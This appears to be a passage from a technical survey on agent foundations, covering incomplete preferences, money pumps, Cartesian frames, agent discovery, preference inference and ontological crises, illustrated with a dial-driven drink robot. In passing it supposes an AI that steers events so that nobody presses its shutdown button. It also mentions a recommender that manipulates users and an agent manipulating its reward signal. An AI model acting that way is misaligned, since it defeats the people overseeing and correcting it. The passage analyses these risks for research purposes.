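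In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley applied similar reasoning to the pizza example. An agent that knows it can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni will make at least the first trade. It may stop at anchovy, which it can't rank against pepperoni, but even without a contract it won't be left with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni. Wentworth replied that real agents seldom know which offers will follow. Thornley answered that the agent can treat the first trade as a gamble, for example with even chances of getting pepperoni or being left with anchovy.

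They and other readers then disagreed about whether an agent makes a mistake if it has no preference between this gamble and the mushroom pizza and keeps the mushroom. One reader thought it does, because half the time the agent misses pepperoni, and the other half it has mushroom, which it can't rank against anchovy. Thornley replied that the agent makes a mistake only if it prefers the gamble as a whole. Thornley seems right about what the preferences imply, since "can't rank" doesn't mean "at least as good". But it also follows from this reply that an agent can keep missing the pepperoni indefinitely without making a mistake.

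*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives the most developed version of the defence. Under its proposed rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent compares whole plans. It may follow any plan that is acceptable now, unless another currently acceptable plan was clearly better at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The proofs cover naive and sophisticated planners, but for naive planners facing uncertainty they assume that the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Petersen gives no separate proof for resolute planners because they, by definition, keep to the plan they chose at the start.

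The offers of (4, 0) and (0, 4) show how the rule works. An agent with both members' utility functions has four plans.

| Plan | Expected utilities |
|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | (1, 1) |
| Accept either offer | (2, 2) |
| Accept only (4, 0) | (2.5, 0.5) |
| Accept only (0, 4) | (0.5, 2.5) |

Accepting either offer scores higher on each utility function than refusing both, so the agent won't refuse both. It takes the gain and still has no preference between (2, 1) and (1, 2), which greatly weakens the argument that missed gains push agents towards a single utility function. But the rule also permits the agent to accept only (4, 0), because no other plan scores higher on both functions. Two people who each had a veto would never agree to that plan, because it leaves the second person with less than refusing would. An agent with incomplete preferences can therefore neglect one of its utility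 functions in a way that two people with vetoes could not neglect one of their members.

Another worry is that the agent's choices will gradually fill the gaps in its preferences until it behaves as if they were complete. Petersen argues that this does not happen if the agent knows all its options from the start. If a mule can't rank hay against water and walks towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule had no preference when it set off. When options appear that the agent had not foreseen, some gaps may close in practice, but Petersen proves a limit on how many can.

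Wentworth replied that this moves the problem to the first step. If the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences, the people around it have to deal with those preferences from then on. This matters for Thornley's proposal to use gaps in preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. Such a system might pick a plan in which nobody presses its shutdown button and then work to keep it that way. Whether it would do so depends on which plans it can't rank. Petersen's theorems don't specify those plans, so the designer has to.

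Thornley also concedes that an agent has little reason to preserve the gaps in its preferences. If it can't rank tea against coffee, coming to prefer coffee won't lead to anything it now considers worse. So the argument that agents preserve their goals doesn't show that they will preserve a lack of preference.

### When the machinery of choice is for sale

The proof that nobody can money-pump a committee assumes that trades don't change how the committee makes decisions. According to *Why Subagents?*, a market never chooses between two distributions of wealth, because its traders won't give their wealth away. A reader asked why the model should exclude such internal facts from the system's preferences. Wentworth answered that "internal" means whatever the system can't choose between, even if outsiders can observe it. Wentworth thought that a committee that also had preferences about the parts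 it uses to make decisions would be a "self-referential mess", though one worth studying as a problem of embedded agency.

An embedded agent can't avoid exploitation so easily, because its decision-making parts are in the world and a trader may offer to buy them. For example, the trader could also buy vetoes from members who consider only the current offer.

| Offer | Who has a veto when it comes | Utilities afterwards |
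|---|---|---|
| Member two gives up its veto and gains 0.5 | Both members | (1, 1.5) |
| Member one gains 1, member two loses 1.5 | Member one | (2, 0) |
| Member one hands its veto to member two and gains 0.5 | Member one | (2.5, 0) |
| Member two gains 0.5, member one loses 2.5 | Member two | (0, 0.5) |

The committee started at (1, 1), and both members are now worse off. Everyone with a veto approved each trade, so the committee followed its rule. The pump worked again because control passed from one member to the other, as it does when the robot's dial moves.

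Members who look ahead would ask for more in exchange for a veto. But to value a veto, member two has to predict which trades the committee will later accept, and this depends on who will hold the vetoes by then. With a short, known list of offers, the members can start from the last one and work backwards. If the offers never end, the members have no last offer to start from and have to work out the value of a veto and the committee's behaviour together. Neither Wentworth's committee nor the contracts that replace it include a method for this.

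A 2026 proposal suggests that inner conflict may be useful to an agent. It treats preferences as competing for the agent's attention, with most staying inactive until something triggers them. For example, a vegan whose family serves chicken at Christmas has to either go against his principles or disappoint his relatives. If he eats the chicken, he feels guilty and may later donate to an animal charity, so the preference that lost still influences what he does. On this view, inconsistency might protect an agent from satisfying a preference by tampering with its own mind, since its other preferences would still be competing for control. The proposal has no mathematical model yet, so it is hard to tell when the protection would work.

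It is also unclear whether the rival preferences would stay in balance. A reader of the proposal gave the example of a person who wakes up with a hangover. Her wish to get work done gives her a reason to weaken her taste for parties, but that taste concerns only the near future, so it gives her no reason to protect it. Over time the long-term wish should prevail, and the useful conflict would end. The same reader noted that many people keep drinking for years, perhaps because friends and advertising keep reviving the taste, or because it has become part of how they see themselves.

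## What settles where the agent ends and what it prefers?

The trader can profit from the dial that moves every night even if the robot's aim never changes. Suppose the dial hangs on the kitchen wall and shows which drink the robot's owner wants. A robot that always aims to please its owner, but wrongly assumes that today's reading will still hold on day five, makes the same swaps and loses the same four coins as a robot whose own preferences change with the dial.

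The robot behaves the same way in both cases, and its wiring might also be the same, with one cable from the dial to the arm. If the dial is part of the robot, turning it changes θ, and someone has to decide which setting should be used to score the week. If the dial is outside the robot, turning it only changes a percept, as the closed train line did for the traveller, and the standard model needs no change. Every model of preference change starts by treating some part of the world as the agent and some part of the agent as its preferences. The robot's screws and casing are a poor guide to either choice, since a visitor could unscrew the dial and rehang it on a longer cable. Soares notes that the boundary between an agent and its environment can shift over time.

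### A boundary that one can move

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) treats the boundary between agent and environment as a choice of description. A Cartesian frame has a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a rule that gives the possible world resulting from each pair of options. The frame can be written as a matrix, with a row for each agent option and a column for each environment option.

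If the dial is part of the robot, then on a day when the robot makes one drink, its options include the dial's position, and nothing in the environment is left to vary.

| Robot's options, dial inside | The environment |
|---|---|
| Set T, make tea | Tea at T |
| Set T, make coffee | Coffee at T |
| Set C, make tea | Tea at C |
| Set C, make coffee | Coffee at C |

An operation called externalising moves a choice out of the agent. To externalise the dial, we group these four options by dial position. The groups become the columns of a new frame, and its rows are all the ways of picking one member from each group.

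| Robot's options, dial outside | Dial at T | Dial at C |
|---|---|---|
| Always make tea | Tea at T | Tea at C |
| Always make coffee | Coffee at T | Coffee at C |
| Make what the dial favours | Tea at T | Coffee at C |
| Make the other drink | Coffee at T | Tea at C |

The reverse operation, internalising, pairs each column with each row, which gives eight options. Some are duplicates, since "set T, always make tea" and "set T, make what the dial favours" both lead to tea at T. Garrabrant and colleagues count frames as equivalent if they match once duplicates are removed, and removing them here gives the first table again.

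The robot without its dial is a "subagent" of the robot with its dial, just as one player is a subagent of a team. A robot that has bolted its dial at T is a different kind of subagent, one that faces the same environment with fewer options.

The choice of frame affects whether the robot has acted well. Suppose we replace each world with its value according to the dial setting in that world, so that tea at T has value 1 and coffee at C has value 2. In the first frame, the best option has value 2, so a robot that makes tea at T has not chosen the best option. In the second, following the dial is best in both columns, so the same robot has done as well as it could.

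The framework gives no reason to prefer either frame. It also has no probabilities yet, so it cannot express maximising expected utility. A frame separates what the agent chooses from what it does not choose, rather than the robot from the kitchen. The agent chooses freely among the frame's rows, so a dial in the robot's chest that turns only when a rock hits it belongs with the environment.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

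In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) look for an agent's boundary by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

The main example is a mouse on a row of three icy squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Each variable has a "mechanism", the rule by which it depends on the others, such as how slippery the ice is or how the mouse chooses. The test has three steps.

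1. Change one mechanism at a time, give the mouse a chance to learn of the change, and see whether its way of choosing responds. At first, going right finds the cheese 70% of the time. If the cheese is usually on the left instead, going right finds it only 30% of the time, so the mouse goes left. It also switches if the ice makes it slip three times out of four.
2. Find out which of these things matter to the mouse for their own sake. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops responding to the ice, so its position was only a means. Nothing in the model lies beyond getting the cheese, so that counts as the mouse's utility.
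3. Remove the effects of the mouse's choice. If choosing left or right no longer moves it, it stops responding to where the cheese is, which confirms that the choice was a decision made for the sake of the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, this procedure finds the right decisions, utilities and agents. One assumption is that every agent chooses optimally in every situation. Another is that no two agents share a utility. If a person and a robot assistant have the same goal, the procedure wrongly merges them into one agent.

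One could test the dial robot by swapping the pipes behind its two buttons, so that the tea button produces coffee. If the robot contains only a circuit that presses the tea button whenever the dial is at T, it keeps pressing that button and fails. If it works out which button to press from its table of values, it changes buttons and passes. A thermostat fails a similar test, in which someone replaces its heater with a cooler. Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat's designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. The same is true of a trained program that no longer learns, taken together with its training.

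A robot that passes the test is an agent, but the test does not settle whether its dial is part of its preferences. The modeller can treat the dial as an ordinary variable that the robot reads, in which case the robot has one unchanging rule, which is to make the drink the dial is set to. Or the modeller can treat the dial as part of the mechanism that turns drinks into utility, in which case turning it changes the robot's goal and the robot adapts. Kenton and colleagues explain the difference by imagining many rounds of the same game, in which a change to a mechanism lasts through every round and a change to an ordinary variable affects only one. That standard oddly makes the distinction depend on how often the dial moves, so a dial that moves every night is a signal and one that moves once a year is a preference.

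*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the related objection that the procedure identifies an agent in the mouse's world only when the model includes mechanism variables, although the causal models with and without them are essentially the same. It instead proposes using ordinary causal models and measuring goal-directedness by degree, according to how well a goal predicts what the system does.

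Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the robot makes drinks to please its owner but the model leaves out the owner's pleasure, the drink appears as the robot's final goal. The choice of variables can also change the number of agents. In one common design for a learning system, an "actor" picks actions and a "critic" predicts their rewards. A detailed model of this system contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains only one agent.

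An earlier proposal for a safer recommender system had it maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing them. Kenton and colleagues point out that designers usually fit such a model to past clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the fitted model would change, and so would the system's policy. By their test, the system is therefore influencing people in a goal-directed way, even though the causal diagram used to show that it was safe is accurate.

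### Many preferences for one pattern of behaviour

Even if everyone agrees where the robot ends and knows that all it does is make tea at T and coffee at C, several accounts of its preferences still fit that behaviour.

| What the robot wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| The drink the dial favours | It picks the best action |
| Tea every day | It picks the best action at T and the worst at C |
| Nothing | It follows a habit |
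| To do exactly what it does | It picks the best action |
| To avoid the drink the dial favours | It always picks the worst action |

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes each account as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a "planner" that turns a reward function into a policy. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. The paper proves that for every reward function and every policy, some planner makes them fit, because a planner can ignore R and always output π.

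Watching the robot for longer would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. Acting on a guess can also lead to a large loss. A 2017 theorem by Everitt and four colleagues implies that, whatever an observer does on the robot's behalf, there is a reward function under which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair (p, R), a planner and a reward, by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair that fits can be used to compute the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into a pair in which the agent wants nothing and follows a habit. That explanation is therefore about as short as any that fits. Simplicity also fails to distinguish a desire from its opposite, because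 reversing both the planner and the reward gives another pair that fits and is hardly any longer.

The explanation people would find sensible is probably longer than the empty ones, because it has to include the ways people go wrong. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A good account of their preferences would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the sensible explanation is longer, and they concede that their results depend on using a reasonable programming language. In a contrived language, the sensible explanation could be the shortest.

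They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply these. People evidently share some of them, since they often agree about each other's motives. The causal test also relies on one, that agents choose optimally. Without it, the test could not distinguish the ordinary mouse from one that hated cheese and always chose the worst action by its own preferences, because both would respond to every change in the same way. Finding a table of values inside the robot would not remove the need for such an assumption, because the robot could be minimizing those values.

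### Which preferences does a piece of physics have?

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, makes such assumptions explicit. Preference utilitarianism is the view that one should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. To apply it to a world of cells like Conway's Game of Life, one needs to know which patterns of cells have preferences and what they are. Oesterheld treats each utility function u as a hypothesis about a pattern, or "structure", that exists at step i, and applies Bayes' theorem:

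P(u | structure at i) = P(structure at i | u) · P(u) / P(structure at i)

The prior P(u) is higher for simpler utility functions u. The likelihood, P(structure at i | u), is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have put that structure at i. Nearly every structure increases entropy, so doing so is little evidence that increasing entropy is a structure's goal.

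Suppose there are only two hypotheses about the dial robot. "Tea every day" is simpler and has a prior of 0.8, and "whatever the dial favours" has a prior of 0.2. Someone who wanted tea every day would build this robot one time in 1,000, while someone who wanted the dial obeyed would build it one time in ten. The second hypothesis then has a posterior probability of 0.02/0.0208, or about 96%. Oesterheld defines a structure's welfare as the average of all the utility functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. If the robot turns its dial and makes coffee for four days, the week is worth 8 by the second function and 0 by the first, so its welfare is about 7.7. For Oesterheld, only the structure exists and its preferences consist entirely of this weighted average, so the average is not an estimate of some true utility.

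This approach counts every finite set of cells at every moment as a structure, so it doesn't have to draw a boundary. The robot with its dial, the robot without its dial, and the robot without one finger are all structures. Oesterheld expects meaningless structures to get utility functions that are the same whatever happens, so that they make no difference to the total. But structures like the robot without one finger are not meaningless. They would get nearly the same preferences as the whole robot, so the total would count the robot many times.

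Oesterheld also notes that nobody can compute the sums, that the priors are subjective, and that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the result. The likelihood also depends on what it is rational to choose, which decision theorists still dispute. The greatest weakness is that the method equates a structure's preferences with those of someone who would choose it. The program that protects a heart because it wants to count gliders is a good choice for someone who cares only about the heart, so the formula makes it more probable that the program cares about the heart too. The hypothetical chooser also stands outside the world, as Orseau and Ring's programmers did.

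### When a goal no longer refers to anything

Even an agent that knows its own utility function may be unable to apply it after changing its model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all. It can now predict the world better, but it can't tell which states it wants. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis because an agent's "ontology" is the set of states and objects in its model of the world.

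De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old model to the new one. A map φ gives the probability that each state in the new model corresponds to each state in the old one. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states, weighted by these probabilities. To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a map in the other direction, and chooses both maps so that each model simulates the other as closely as possible. For example, translating to the old model, taking a step to the left there, and translating back should predict the effect of a step to the left in the new model. The two models should also predict the same observations.

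In the test case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A computer search, run ten times from random starting points, produced a map that matches each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one and splits the new middle square almost evenly between the two old inner squares. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as one would hope.

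The answer is less obvious for other goals. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left. The same map gives the second square of the new corridor a value of 1 and the middle square, which the agent used to think did not exist, a value of about 0.5. The agent has only learned a fact, but its new preference depends on the rule for translating as well as on that fact and its old preferences. By the test that separated the businessman from the traveller, this looks like a fundamental preference change, although no experience altered what the agent cared about.

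De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, takes too much computation for large models, and assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. An agent can avoid the problem by valuing only its percepts, as AIXI does, because the set of possible percepts never changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate.

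### Valuing computations

Another solution is to define values in terms that no discovery in physics can make obsolete. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, defines them in terms of computations. An agent in this theory cares about which programs the universe runs and what they output, whatever the universe is made of. If it wants diamonds, for example, it values runs of the physics that its designers used to define diamonds. It can then replace atoms with quantum fields in its model of the world and keep its goal.

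The agent now has to work out which programs a physical world is running. Soares had pointed out how hard it is to say what it means for a world to "embed" an algorithm. The answer that Kosoy and Appel give is the "bridge transform". They write Γ for the set of all ways the outputs of programs could turn out and Φ for the set of physical states. A hypothesis is a joint belief about both. The bridge transform extends this belief:

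from Γ × Φ to Γ × 2^Γ × Φ

The new middle term is a set α of possible outputs that nothing in the physical world distinguishes. If a program's output is the same in every member of α, the universe is running that program. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp comes on with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.3 if it is 1. The lamp carries information about the output, and the probability that the program is not running is at most 1 − (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.4. If the lamp came on equally often either way, it would give no evidence that the program was running.

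The transform requires the agent's beliefs to be a set of probability distributions with no weights assigned to them. With ordinary probabilities, nearly every program would count as running all the time, much as any universe could be said to compute 2 + 2.

The theory also measures how well a program G serves a given loss function, which is a utility function with the sign reversed:

g(G) = −log P(a random policy has a loss no greater than G's)

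If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as G, G scores 10 bits. A natural next step is to look for the loss function that G minimizes unusually well and treat it as G's goal. Kosoy has since proposed an AI that would identify the people it should help by finding the agents among the programs that were running before the AI was switched on.

For the dial robot, the agent's boundary is the line between a program and its input. If the dial's position is part of the input, there is one program, which responds differently to T and C. If the position is part of the code, turning the dial replaces one program with another that has its own goal. The physical facts are the same in both cases, and the theory takes G as given.

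"Infra-Bayesian Physicalism" identifies the "monotonicity principle" as its main concern. The principle is, roughly, that an outcome can never get worse because the universe runs more computations. It follows from the bridge transform, which can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, since a closer look at the physics might always reveal more. If an agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green one, then seeing neither must be the worst outcome and seeing both the best. For any agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of the agent can never be bad.

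People can easily imagine outcomes worse than death, as a reader of the essay objected. The theory also cannot express the preferences of a robot that would rather not exist than make coffee. Kosoy and Appel suggest several replies, including that people are not perfect physicalists, that an agent can never be certain that death is the end, and that one should simply accept the principle. They offer these as possibilities rather than a solution, and none is satisfying.

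### Goals in a self-model

A proposal from 2026 defines goals from the agent's own point of view. It divides the world into the agent, the external world, and the processes that connect them, including observations and actions. The agent's model of the world contains a model of the agent itself. The agent's goals are the events in this self-model that are likely, but only if the agent acts to bring them about.

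If the robot's self-model gives a 95% chance of tea by noon, but almost no chance if the robot stands still, then tea is its goal. When the dial moves, the robot expects to make coffee instead, and its goal changes. If the robot regards the dial as a signal from its owner, its self-model might instead contain a single event that stays the same when the dial moves, "the owner gets the right drink". The definition could separate a robot that changes its mind from one that follows instructions, even if both behave alike. The distinction depends on what each robot represents about itself, so the definition does not apply to a robot that is only a circuit.

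The definition also wrongly includes side effects. When the robot makes tea, it is likely to use electricity, and this depends on its action, but it does not make tea in order to use electricity. And the definition leaves out unlikely goals, such as the prize a person hopes for when she buys a lottery ticket.

This definition also has trouble with changing preferences. Suppose the robot is at T, knows that its dial will move to C on day three, and has no bolt. Its self-model correctly predicts that it will make coffee on day three. The coffee is likely, and it will exist only because the robot makes it, so by this definition it is already one of the robot's goals on day one. But at T the robot gives coffee no value, and if it had a bolt, it would have bolted the dial to prevent the coffee from being made.
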